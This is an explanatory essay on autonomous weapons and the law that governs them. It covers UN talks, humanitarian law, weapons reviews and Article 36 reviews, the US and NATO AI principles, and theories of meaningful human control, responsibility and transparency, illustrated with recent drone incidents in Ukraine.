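# Human Control, Responsibility and Transparency in Autonomous Weapons

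## Autonomous weapons and the law that already applies to them

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Navies have had weapons of roughly this kind for decades, mainly to shoot down missiles. Small computers that can recognise objects in camera images have since become cheap enough for disposable drones, and in 2026 both Russia and Ukraine were testing drones that choose their own targets.

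United Nations documents call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in Geneva has spent several years drafting elements of possible rules for them. Its December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defines them in nearly the same way as above, as a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention.

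Both definitions depend on their verbs, so it helps to divide an attack into steps. Armed forces do this in various ways, but five steps are enough here. To *find* an object, a person or machine has to notice that it is there. To *identify* it is to work out what it is, such as a tank, a tractor or an incoming missile. To *select* it is to settle on it as the object to attack. To *engage* it is to use force against it. To *assess* is to look afterwards at what the attack hit and whether to attack again. A machine can do any of these steps without doing the others. For instance, a missile can steer itself to a point on a map without selecting the target.

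### Which steps the machine performs

| Step | Landmine | Ship's close-in defence gun | Loitering munition that hunts radars | Drone that loses its radio link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Machine: a fuse senses pressure or contact | Machine: radar | Machine: a receiver picks up radar signals | Person, through the drone's camera |
| Identify | Nobody | Machine, from speed and course | Machine, by comparing the signal with a stored list | Person, sometimes with software's help |
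| Select | Nobody | Machine, in automatic mode | Machine | Person |
| Engage | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine, once the link is gone |
| Assess | Nobody | Machine | Nobody, unless someone sends another aircraft | Person, if another drone can look |

Soldiers decide where to lay a landmine, but it then explodes under whatever is heavy enough to set it off, whether a soldier or a farmer, possibly years later. A landmine is not an autonomous weapon under the definition used here, because it does not identify or select targets, though some writers count it as a primitive one. The comparison is still useful because the harm mines do to civilians comes from the long gap between a person's decision and the explosion.

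The close-in gun is at the other end. The US Navy's Phalanx, in service since about 1980, is a rapid-firing gun with its own radar. In automatic mode it searches for fast objects heading for the ship, identifies which are threats, fires, and tracks the results. A missile skimming the sea leaves the crew only seconds, so they hand over all five steps. They can also switch the gun off, and it protects a small zone where there are usually few civilians. But it does make mistakes. In 1991 the Phalanx on the frigate USS *Jarrett* fired at a cloud of chaff (metal strips that decoy radar) that the battleship USS *Missouri* had released, and some rounds hit the *Missouri*.

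A loitering munition is a flying bomb that circles over an area until it has a target. The Israeli Harpy is designed to dive onto air-defence radars. Its users choose the area and the kinds of radar signal that count as targets, then launch it. They do not know which radar it will strike, when it will strike, or who will be beside the radar. The Harpy performs about as many steps as the ship's gun, but it operates over a much larger area and for hours.

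In the last column, the pilot finds, recognises and marks a vehicle. The drone's software then keeps the vehicle in view and flies the drone into it, even if jamming cuts the radio link on the way. By the definition above, this drone is not an autonomous weapon, because a human chose the target. The classification gets harder if the drone loses sight of the vehicle and has to pick it out again among several others, because the software is then selecting the target.

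### What is in use

That last case is now common in Ukraine. Both sides jam each other's radio links, and a drone that needs a pilot until impact is of little use if it loses its video feed a few hundred metres from the target. The Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026) reports growing use of drones that can finish a mission after Russian jamming has cut off the operator. According to the news agency УНН's *Без GPS и постоянной связи* (2026), AI also helps drones and missiles to navigate, recognise targets and correct their course under jamming. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of reporting by The New York Times, reports that armies have so far made wide use of machine vision for just one task, which is locking onto a target shortly before impact, after an operator has picked it.

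There are at least two reported exceptions, and the evidence for them is uneven. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) relays an account by the head of Aero Center, a Ukrainian drone maker, of a one-off field test in which quadcopters flew to the front line and then switched to a mode that attacked any target found in a set area. Piloted drones sent afterwards to check the results found a couple of dead Russian soldiers, and the company inferred that the quadcopters had killed them. The claim rests on the manufacturer's word. In the same report, a Ukrainian commander says his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems, in which humans make the key decisions.

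The other exception is better documented. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Operators had directed it to the station, but it chose its own target on the last stretch. It had apparently been trained to recognise propane tanks, but it failed to get around a neighbouring building and never reached them, The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) recounts. As physical signs of autonomy, investigators point out that the drones in the attack had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, transmitted no radio signals, and carried small Nvidia computers. The computer in the fatal drone was unencrypted and held terrain images and code listing the kinds of object to attack. These findings come from Ukrainian officials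 and experts, who have an interest in the story. Reporters photographed the computers inside two other drones from the same campaign, according to Meduza, but the Times article does not show the wreckage of the fatal drone.

A person had chosen the petrol station, although headlines such as *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) called this drone "fully autonomous". The drone still meets the definition because it selected which object at the station to hit. The chair of the Geneva talks took a similar view of the disputed 2026 wording, explaining in a UN transcript that a system still counts if people give it a class of targets and it selects the objects within that class.

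### Decision-support systems

A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets while a human decides whether to attack. It contains no weapon. It may search drone video, phone records or satellite images to produce a list of targets. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes in an essay on the talks that Israel has reportedly used such systems in Gaza.

An autonomous weapon selects its own targets, while decision-support software leaves that choice to a person. The same recognition software can be used for both. In *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, Мартищенко quotes a Ukrainian user who says the AI detects a target from a kilometre away and marks it with a small square, when the person may not see it at all. The software supports a decision if the pilot looks at the square and then decides, but the drone is an autonomous weapon if it picks one of the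 squares and attacks by itself. Changing from the first use to the second may not require new hardware.

The draft UN characterisation of autonomous weapons excludes decision-support systems, and SIPRI sets out the arguments for and against this. Critics say that software which shapes targeting decisions raises many of the same legal and humanitarian concerns, and that the experts' mandate can cover it because it includes emerging technologies "in the area of" these weapons. The argument for the exclusion is that states took years to reach even a working description of autonomous weapons, and adding another technology could force them to start again. But the exclusion lets an army stay outside any rule written only for autonomous weapons by keeping a person at the approval step, even if that person approves nearly everything the software proposes.

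### The rules on attacks

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict. Le Poidevin (2026) reports in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* that states agree IHL applies to autonomous weapons. Some states, including Russia and the United States, say IHL is sufficient and oppose new binding rules. Others want new rules to close what they see as gaps in accountability, because IHL places duties on states and individuals, not machines.

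Under every rule below, only the people who build, buy, order and launch a drone, and the state they serve, can break the law. So when a machine identifies and selects targets, a person still has to make the legal judgement, but earlier and knowing less about what the scene will look like when the weapon strikes.

*Distinction* means that attackers may target only combatants, military objectives, and civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting. A petrol station is normally a protected civilian object, but it can become a military objective if an army column starts refuelling there and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Even if a drone recognises propane tanks without error, that does not settle whether attacking them is lawful, because the tanks look the same in both cases.

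*Proportionality* forbids an attack when the civilian harm that the attacker should expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Destroying an air-defence radar in an empty field raises no difficulty under this rule. If the same radar stands in the courtyard of an occupied apartment block, the attack may be unlawful, even though the radar is still a military objective. A munition that homes in on radar signals receives the same signal in both places. The law has no formula for "excessive". Whether an attack is lawful depends on what the commander could reasonably expect beforehand, so it can be lawful even if it kills civilians, or unlawful even if it happens to kill nobody.

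*Precautions in attack* are the feasible steps that attackers must take to spare civilians: checking that the target is what they think it is, choosing the weapon and the moment that will do the least incidental harm, and calling off an attack that turns out to be wrong. Suppose an operator is flying a drone at an ammunition truck when a bus pulls up next to the truck. If there is still time to turn away, and hitting the bus would be excessive, the operator must turn away. If jamming has already cut the link, nobody can turn the drone away, and the legal question is whether it was reasonable, at launch, to send it down a road with buses on it when it was likely to lose its link.

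### Weapons reviews

Those rules govern each attack, whereas a weapons review is a state's own legal examination of a new weapon before it is used. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires the treaty's parties to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". The duty starts while a state is studying or developing the weapon, and it also covers weapons that a state buys.

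Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, whether it causes needless suffering by design, and whether its users can direct it at a specific military objective. For an autonomous weapon, the last question is partly an engineering one, because the answer depends on, for example, how often the software mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle and whether that rate changes in snow or in a town. Reviewers can hardly answer it unless they specify where and against what the weapon will be used.

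Article 36 binds the more than 170 states that are party to the Protocol, including Russia, Ukraine, China and the United Kingdom, but not the United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran or Turkey. The United States reviews new weapons anyway, under its own military regulations. Some lawyers, including at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), argue that every state must conduct reviews, because a state that has not examined a weapon cannot know whether it can use it lawfully. The argument is sensible, but not all the non-parties accept that they have this obligation.

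The duty is limited even for states that are party to the treaty. The treaty sets no procedure for reviews, gives no outside body the power to check them, and does not require states to publish them. Software changes also make it harder to tell when a review is due. A state may approve a drone trained to recognise tanks and later load it with code that recognises fuel tanks. The hardware is the same but the targets are different, so the sensible reading is that the drone needs a new review. However, Article 36 refers only to a "new" weapon and leaves the state to decide when a change makes a weapon new.

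### Where states discuss new rules

The main forum for talks on autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that restricts weapons its parties consider excessively injurious or indiscriminate. It has 128 states parties and works through separate protocols, for example on mines and on blinding lasers. In 2013 the parties agreed to hold expert meetings on autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 they told the Group of Governmental Experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The group was to draft the contents of an agreement without deciding whether it would be binding. Despite its name, the group consists of government delegations, and a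 Dutch chair led it through successive versions of the draft between 2024 and 2026.

The CCW decides by consensus, so a single state party can block a text by formally objecting, even if all the others support it. The UN General Assembly, by contrast, can adopt decisions by a two-thirds majority, and many frustrated states would like to move the subject there. SIPRI points out that staying in the CCW has an advantage, because the large military powers take part in it and an agreement without them would have limited effect. Consensus also encourages wording that each side can read in its own way. In September 2026 the group agreed on a text defining the weapons, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described as a first step towards treaty talks, though the title of EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) questions whether the consensus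 amounted to agreement. In November the states parties failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026).

### The three requirements

Human control, responsibility and transparency recur in proposals for new rules. Human control means that people can determine, limit and stop what a weapon does before and during its use. Responsibility means that a person, an organisation or a state answers for what the weapon does. Transparency means that operators, investigators, other states and anyone else who needs information about the weapon and its use can get it.

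## How control, responsibility and transparency differ

Control, responsibility and transparency are all ways of keeping people in charge of a weapon, but an army that meets one of these requirements may not meet the others. Five questions help to distinguish them.

| | Human control | Responsibility | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it ask for? | People can determine, limit and stop what the weapon does | A person, an organisation or a state answers for what the weapon does | A named audience can get information about the weapon and its use |
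| When must it hold? | Before launch and until impact | Duties exist from development onwards, but the answering comes after the event | Before use for reviewers, during use for operators, afterwards for investigators |
| Who bears it? | Designers, commanders and operators | Whoever had duties concerning the weapon, and the state they serve | Manufacturers and armed forces, which hold the information |
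| To whom do they owe it? | Everyone the weapon could hit | Victims, and the court or other body that judges the conduct | The audience that the rule names |
| What counts as a breach? | Nobody could set limits or stop the weapon, even if it harmed no one | Nobody answers for a harm that someone ought to answer for | The audience cannot get the information, or gets false information |

Engineers have to build control and record-keeping into the weapon, because an army cannot add control after a strike and can seldom reconstruct records that its munition never made. Responsibility is more flexible. A government can accept it years after a strike, and a parliament can decide who must pay for such strikes without any change to the hardware.

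The responsibility requirement is breached only if nobody has to answer for an attack. An officer who orders an unlawful attack breaks the law of war, but the requirement is still met if someone has to answer for the attack.

### What "responsible" means

The word "responsible" has several meanings, and people can switch between them in an argument without anyone noticing. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart showed this with a story about a drunken sea captain, which *Hart on Responsibility* takes as its starting point. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of the ship. He drank throughout the voyage, lost the ship, and insisted that the winter storms were responsible. Doctors thought him sane and therefore responsible for his actions, a court held him responsible for the loss, and he was morally responsible for the deaths.

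Hart sorted these uses into four kinds. *Role responsibility* is the set of duties that comes with a job, and the commander of a drone unit has it before any drone takes off. *Causal responsibility* means only that something brought about an outcome, so a storm can have it as well as a person. *Capacity responsibility* is the ability to understand what one is doing and to govern one's conduct accordingly. *Liability responsibility* is being open to blame, punishment or a demand for payment. It helps to split this last kind into legal and moral responsibility, because a court can order people to pay for damage that nobody thinks was their fault.

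The sentence "the operator is responsible for the strike" can mean either that supervising the strike was the operator's job or that the operator deserves blame for it. A duty roster is enough to establish whose job it was, but it helps very little in deciding who deserves blame.

The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS includes the principle that responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". This would be false of causal responsibility, since a munition that targets a bus is among the causes of the deaths. But it makes sense for blame and punishment, and Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, helps to explain why. For Gardner, the basic kind of responsibility is the ability to explain oneself by giving a justification or an excuse. Someone shoved into a bystander has no reasons to give for hitting the bystander, because in that collision he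 was just an object. A munition is always in that position. An engineer can explain why its software mistook a bus for a lorry, but that explanation describes a mechanism, not reasons the munition had for acting. Only the people who built, approved and launched it can give reasons.

### Accountability

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. Bovens includes the possibility of consequences because without it the actor is only volunteering information. The consequences can be informal, and the forum does not have to impose them itself. For example, an ombudsman can expose a failure and leave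 parliament to act on it.

An army that posts a video of a strike on its website is being transparent, but the video alone does not make it accountable by Bovens's definition, because viewers cannot make the officer in charge answer questions. An officer whom a closed military inquiry can question and demote is accountable, even though the public learns nothing. The inquiry still needs information, so Bovens treats openness as a prerequisite of accountability rather than a form of it.

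People can also be responsible without being accountable. An operator who deliberately steers a munition into a bus is morally responsible for the deaths even if no court ever hears of them.

In a later paper, Bovens separates this narrow meaning from a looser one, in which "accountable" is mostly praise for officials who behave well. A ministry can promise accountability in the looser sense without naming anyone who may question it. Bovens also notes that French and Spanish, among other languages, have no exact equivalent of the English distinction between responsibility and accountability. Both are official languages of the United Nations, so diplomats who write "responsible and accountable" into an English draft cannot be sure that the French and Spanish versions will keep the difference.

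### One strike, eight cases

Suppose an army launches a loitering munition over a road that enemy lorries use. The munition misidentifies a civilian bus as a lorry, dives into it and kills the passengers. These facts alone don't show whether the army met the requirements of human control, responsibility or transparency.

In this example, the army meets the control requirement if the crew limited the munition to a suitable area and time and could still have called it off when the bus came into view. It meets the responsibility requirement if a person or the state has to answer for the strike to a body that can impose consequences. It meets the transparency requirement if investigators can get the launch order, the munition's video and the software version it was running.

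| Control | Responsibility | Transparency | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The operator could have turned the munition away. A military court tries the operator and has the full recording. |
| Yes | Yes | No | The operator could have turned it away. The unit's commander faces a court, but nobody stored the video. |
| Yes | No | Yes | The recording shows that the operator saw the bus and did nothing. The state refuses to prosecute or pay, and no other court can hear the case. |
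| Yes | No | No | The operator could have turned it away. Nobody stored the video, the army denies the strike, and there is no inquiry. |
| No | Yes | Yes | Jamming cut the link and the munition flew on. The logs are complete, and the state has to explain itself to a claims tribunal and compensate the families. |
| No | Yes | No | Jamming cut the link and no records survive. The state has to pay anyway, because its law makes it pay for any civilian vehicle its munitions destroy. |
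| No | No | Yes | The logs show second by second how the software mistook the bus for a lorry. Nobody could have intervened, and no court accepts the case. |
| No | No | No | The link was dead, no records survive, and nobody admits to having launched the munition. |

If a human controls the weapon but there are no records of the attack, the court cannot check what the commander says about it, such as that the operator had only two seconds to react or that the bus looked like a lorry on the screen. The judges might convict an innocent operator or acquit a careless one. The army also cannot tell whether it should retrain its crews or repair the software.

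Complete logging lets people explain a strike afterwards but not stop it, so it is not a form of human control, even if an army advertises it as one. If software mislabels a bus and the weapon strikes it when nobody is able to intervene, the log could not have helped the passengers, though it can show exactly when the error occurred and engineers can use it to prevent the next one.

In the case where the operator watches and does nothing, everyone may know who caused the deaths and how, but evidence alone is not enough, because the families have no forum in which to present the recording. If the state pays compensation without any records, the families at least receive money, but they don't learn why their relatives died, and the software may make the same mistake again.

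Real strikes are harder to classify, because an army can partly meet each requirement. Having four seconds to call off a munition gives an operator some control, though perhaps not enough time to recognise a bus. How investigators get their information also matters. Ukrainian investigators learned a good deal about the drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia, but only because its unencrypted computer survived. Russia had given them nothing, and a transparency requirement is weak if it depends on investigators finding intact wreckage.

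### Why people merge them

Much of the confusion comes from a sound and widely held idea in moral philosophy, that people are to blame for a harm only if they controlled their actions and knew, or should have known, what those actions might cause. Duff (2009), in *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, gives the example of a visitor who knocks over a vase. He is not to blame if a running child pushed him into it, because he lacked control, or if someone had just put the vase behind the door he opened, because he could not have known it was there. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, traces a closely related idea through Hart back to Aristotle, that people are responsible for their actions because they can understand the considerations relevant to those actions and direct their own behaviour.

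A drone operator can try to avoid blame by claiming a lack of control ("the link was dead") or a lack of knowledge ("the screen showed a lorry"). Control and information therefore both help to establish who is to blame, which makes it easy to treat control, responsibility and transparency as one thing.

Control, responsibility and transparency do not always occur together. An operator may have complete control over a munition and know exactly what it is about to hit, yet have done nothing wrong, because the target is a tank in an empty field. Blame depends on what the operator knew, or should have known, at the time, whereas transparency also covers what investigators can find out afterwards. Investigators may learn from a log that the software had been mistaking buses for lorries for weeks and that nobody had told the crews. Such records clear the operator and may shift the blame to whoever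 knew about the fault and kept quiet.

Loose vocabulary makes it easier to merge control, responsibility and transparency. Bovens cites a scheme by the political scientist Jonathan Koppell that divides accountability into five dimensions, including transparency, controllability and responsibility. Under that scheme, someone who asks for "accountability" in autonomous weapons could mean any of these three requirements.

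A single measure can also serve several purposes. The UN draft lists understandable interfaces and training as ways to promote responsibility and accountability. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, welcomed the same measures in its statement *Box V* (2026) because they help users understand the weapons, which it considers a component of meaningful human control. The measures could equally be classed as transparency towards operators. None of these classifications is wrong, but if a treaty lists training under only one heading, a government can claim to have met that requirement by running a course, even though a course cannot restore contact with a jammed drone or ensure that someone is held accountable for a strike.

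### Whether responsibility depends on control

In the same statement, which Jennifer Menninger delivered to the Geneva talks on 4 March 2026, Stop Killer Robots makes the stronger claim that responsibility and accountability can be meaningful only if there is meaningful human control over the weapon. If that is right, two of the eight cases are impossible or a sham, because in them somebody answers for the bus although nobody could have called off the munition.

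The claim is too strong for law in general. Under strict liability, a person can be legally responsible without fault, and sometimes without control. Duff gives the example of the English offence of letting polluting matter into protected water, which people can commit even if they could not reasonably have known they were doing so. The offence of being found drunk in a highway covers a man whom police officers have carried into the road. States can also be responsible under international law for what their armed forces do, whether or not any particular soldier could have prevented it.

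The state had some control over the munition, because its officers chose to launch it. A defender of the claim could cite this, but the campaign demands much more control over weapons. If a decision to launch were enough, nearly every autonomous weapon would meet the campaign's demand.

The better reply depends on the word "meaningful". Perhaps a state that pays for a destroyed bus under a strict rule has only paid compensation, and meaningful responsibility requires that someone deserve the blame. This reading makes the claim far more plausible, and Duff's discussion of criminal law supports it. A conviction condemns a person as a wrongdoer, which is unjust if the person lacked control or was ignorant through no fault of their own. Duff cites a 1964 British drugs law under which someone who reasonably believed he was carrying baking powder was guilty if it was actually a prohibited drug.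 If that is unfair, convicting a soldier of a war crime for a strike they could neither foresee nor prevent would be much worse.

Duff reports a practical argument for strict liability. Proving what defendants knew is expensive and often difficult, and if prosecutors have to do it every time, more careless people will escape conviction and the law will deter less. But the argument's supporters apply it only to offences with fairly light penalties, so it does little to justify strict liability for war crimes. It is more persuasive for compensation. An army that must pay for every bus it destroys has a reason to be careful about where it launches, and to buy munitions that it can call off. Here the rule on responsibility comes first and encourages control, which reverses the order in the campaign's claim.

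Even for blame, as for the legal duty to take precautions, the relevant control can lie in the commander's decision to launch despite the risk of jamming. It does not have to be control over the weapon in its last seconds. The original claim therefore holds only in a narrower form. A person can fairly be blamed for the burning of the bus only if they controlled something relevant and knew, or should have known, about the risk. If everyone involved took reasonable care and the bus still burned, there may be nobody to blame, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

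Much responsibility remains even then, because blame is only one part of it. Duff separates *answerability*, the duty to explain what one has done, from *liability* to blame or punishment. If my steering fails without warning and I drive into your parked car, I am not to blame, but you can expect me to tell you how it happened and could criticise me if I left without explaining. Duff argues that ordinary morality requires people to answer for the harm they cause, even by accident. By the same reasoning, the commander who launched the munition owes the families an explanation even if nobody could have stopped it.

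Some laws already work this way. Under the British Food Safety Act of 1990, a shopkeeper who sells unsafe food can avoid conviction by proving she took all reasonable precautions. The prosecution does not have to prove she was careless. A similar rule for autonomous weapons would require an army to show that it had tested the software and chosen the road with care. It could apply when nobody controlled the munition at the end, but the army would need good records to defend itself.

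The United States accepts that human responsibility for obeying the law cannot pass to machines, but it opposes "meaningful human control" as a fixed formula, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. These positions are consistent, because a state can accept liability for weapons that it does not closely control. But a government that holds both still has to say who would answer for the bus and to whom.

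### Official lists that keep them apart

In February 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for its use of AI, which it reaffirmed in a memorandum of May 2021. Under these principles, AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Responsible", "traceable" and "governable" correspond roughly to the requirements of responsibility, transparency and control. "Responsible" means that personnel exercise judgement and remain responsible for how they develop and use AI. "Traceable" means that the relevant personnel understand the technology and how it was developed, with the help of auditable methods and documents. "Governable" means that people can disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

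The match is imperfect. A weapon that a person can switch off could be governable even if no person chose its target. Traceability is for "relevant personnel", so it provides no transparency to victims or other states.

NATO adopted six principles in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The second calls for clear human responsibility "in order to ensure accountability". Combining the two ideas in one principle is reasonable as long as the wording makes clear, as it does here, which is the means and which is the end.

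NATO's list of six principles still appears to be current, since NATO restated all six in its revised AI strategy of 2024. Its plan for autonomous systems applies them to those that use AI. The principles are political commitments that no court enforces.

Nobody seems to have repealed the American list, but the people in charge have largely stopped referring to it. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of what the administration now calls the Department of War, signed an AI strategy with a section on "clarifying" responsible AI. The strategy (Department of War, 2026) rejects models with ideological "tuning" and orders officials to write permission for "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services. It never mentions the 2020 principles, but it does require the department's AI office to bring all existing AI guidance, which includes those principles, into line with the new directives. It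 also creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute.

Defense One (2026) counted "responsible AI" and ethical considerations among the "blockers" to data sharing that the strategy sets out to remove. That goes further than the strategy's text, which calls for removing whatever holds up data sharing, testing, contracting and hiring. The text does not list responsible AI among these obstacles and treats it under a separate heading. Hegseth was blunter in a speech, saying that the days of "equitable AI" were gone, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. "Equitable" is one of the five principles, and it had meant taking steps to minimise unintended bias. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a paper for programme managers, US Navy lieutenant Courtney (2026) describes the strategy as a shift "from principles to timelines".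 Courtney also notes that the defence act for 2026 requires the department to draw up a framework that includes principles for the ethical use of AI, but this requirement does not oblige it to keep the old ones.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, then set out four "pillars" for AI in national security: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Assurance requires systems to be "controllable", which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Control under that definition includes having some information about the system. Traceability is not a pillar, although the memorandum does require testing.

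The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), presents accountability as central. But the accountability pillar in the memorandum itself is about censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and the civil liberties of Americans, and commanders are accountable for meeting "these obligations". The pillar does not cover foreign civilians, though a reader who saw only the word "accountability" would probably expect it to. Other American law, including the military's own criminal code, still protects those civilians.

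The memorandum also ordered that the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs American autonomous weapons, be updated within 90 days. The update was due around September 2026 but does not seem to have been announced publicly. The 2023 version requires AI in autonomous weapons to be consistent with the 2020 principles. If the update drops that requirement, the principles will lose their most direct connection to weapons.

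Some members of Congress want to write the principles into law. The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in June, would require weapons to follow the principles "as in effect on January 1, 2025", before the current administration took office. The department would also have to publish any revision 30 days before it took effect.

The bill separates responsibility, control and transparency with unusual care. On responsibility, it requires a designated commander to be accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much AI contributed to the choice of target. On control, it requires limits on time, area and targets, and forbids a drone that has lost its communications link from attacking anything that a person had not already selected. On transparency, it calls for hardware and software that personnel with the right clearance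 can audit and have explained to them as far as possible. If the bill became law and an American munition hit the bus, a commander would have to answer for it and investigators would have records to examine, but the families would still have no right to see them. The Senate has referred the bill to its Armed Services Committee.

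## What counts as human control

If human control means that people can determine, limit and stop what a weapon does, nearly every weapon is under some control, because somebody decides to launch it. Engineers, campaigners, philosophers and governments have proposed competing standards for how much more control people need, and a weapon that meets one may fail another.

### In, on and out of the loop

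The most familiar terms describe a person's place in the "loop", the cycle in which a weapon senses its surroundings, chooses an action and carries it out. With a human *in the loop*, the weapon attacks only after a person approves the target. With a human *on the loop*, it attacks by itself while a person watches and can override it. With a human *out of the loop*, it attacks without anyone able to intervene.

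Whether a person is in the loop is a poor measure of how much control they have. An officer who approves targets that software proposes, one every five seconds, from a list of map coordinates is in the loop for every attack but knows almost nothing about what the weapons will hit. A crew that launches a munition with no radio is out of the loop from the moment of launch. But if the munition attacks only howitzers, searches four square kilometres of forest that scouts have just watched, and shuts itself down after half an hour, the crew has a fairly good idea of what it could hit.

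The terms also describe how an army uses a weapon, which can change while the hardware stays the same. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. It can carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop". But the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final decision on each target, which puts a person in the loop. The use of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone is disputed. A 2021 UN report described its possible use in Libya against retreating forces without a data link to an operator, while its manufacturer maintains that an operator carries out its precision strikes.

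A human on the loop can control a weapon only as far as their time and information allow. For this reason, when Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic called for a ban in 2012, they counted a weapon with a human supervisor as fully autonomous if the supervision was limited (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025, *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*).

Officials still offer reassurance that a human is in the loop. A US defence official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under Directive 3000.09, the American policy on autonomous weapons, a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive does not require this. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator", and it sets out how officials may approve one. Perhaps the official meant that a person always launches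 the weapon. In that case the phrase does not rule out any weapon, since a person launches even the munition with no radio.

### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" began as a response to the British government's assurance that its weapons would always remain under human control. In April 2013, Article 36, a British organisation named after the treaty article on weapons reviews, asked the government to explain what that meant and to commit to meaningful control over individual attacks.

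Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a paper for the organisation, explain the adjective. Hardly anyone accepts a machine that uses force under no human control at all. But someone who presses a button whenever a computer prompts them, with no understanding of the situation, has control only in name. Roff and Moyes list four things that make control more than this:

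- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
- The user has accurate information about the aim of the attack, the technology and the surroundings.
- A person judges and acts in time, and can also intervene in time.
- Somebody is accountable to a certain standard.

The officer with the list of coordinates has too little information to exercise human control. The crew with the howitzer-hunting munition may have enough, but they cannot intervene after launch, so whether they exercise control depends on how strictly one reads the third element.

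The fourth element is awkward because, if accountability is part of control, a government's refusal to prosecute an operator would mean that he never had control, even if he could easily have turned the munition away. Article 36's later *Key comments on the current CCW GGE 'rolling text' on autonomous weapons*, written before the March 2025 session, avoids this problem by saying that meaningful human control "ensures" accountability, which makes accountability a result of control. Article 36 also criticises the UN draft there for lacking a clear requirement that users understand the weapon and its likely effects in the place where they use it.

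Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, set a different test with three elements. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful. The weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, must give them effective control over its use. Scharre had led the group that drafted the 2012 version of the American policy, Directive 3000.09, and Horowitz later worked on the 2023 revision.

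They base this list on how soldiers already use weapons. Someone who fires a long-range missile may never see the target and often cannot recall the missile, yet few people would call it uncontrolled. Horowitz and Scharre therefore warn against a standard so strict that ordinary weapons would fail it. Their list includes neither accountability nor the power to intervene after launch, and the howitzer-hunting munition could meet its criteria. The comparison with missiles is limited, however, because a person who fires a missile at a bridge knows its target, while a person who launches an autonomous weapon does not know which object it will attack.

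Article 36's original demand also referred to *individual attacks*, so how much control it requires depends on what counts as one attack. If a commander launches a swarm that destroys eight vehicles over an afternoon, that could be one attack or eight. A government that counts it as one can claim control over all of it based on a single decision made at noon.

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) tries to supply the theory behind the term. It builds on work on free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. They imagine a driver in an instructor's car with two sets of controls. The driver turns right, but if she had tried to do anything else, the instructor would have forced the car to the right anyway. She could not have made the car go elsewhere, but she still steered it, and Fischer and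 Ravizza call this *guidance control*. It requires her decision to come from a process that responds to reasons and is her own.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt these two requirements to machines. The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software and hardware lie between the people and the effects. If the reasons for attacking disappear, the system should not attack. "System" here means the weapon and the people and procedures around it.

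The *tracing* condition requires that the system's conduct be traceable to at least one person who designs or uses the system and has a proper moral understanding of it. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and its possible effects, and must also understand that others may justly blame them for those effects.

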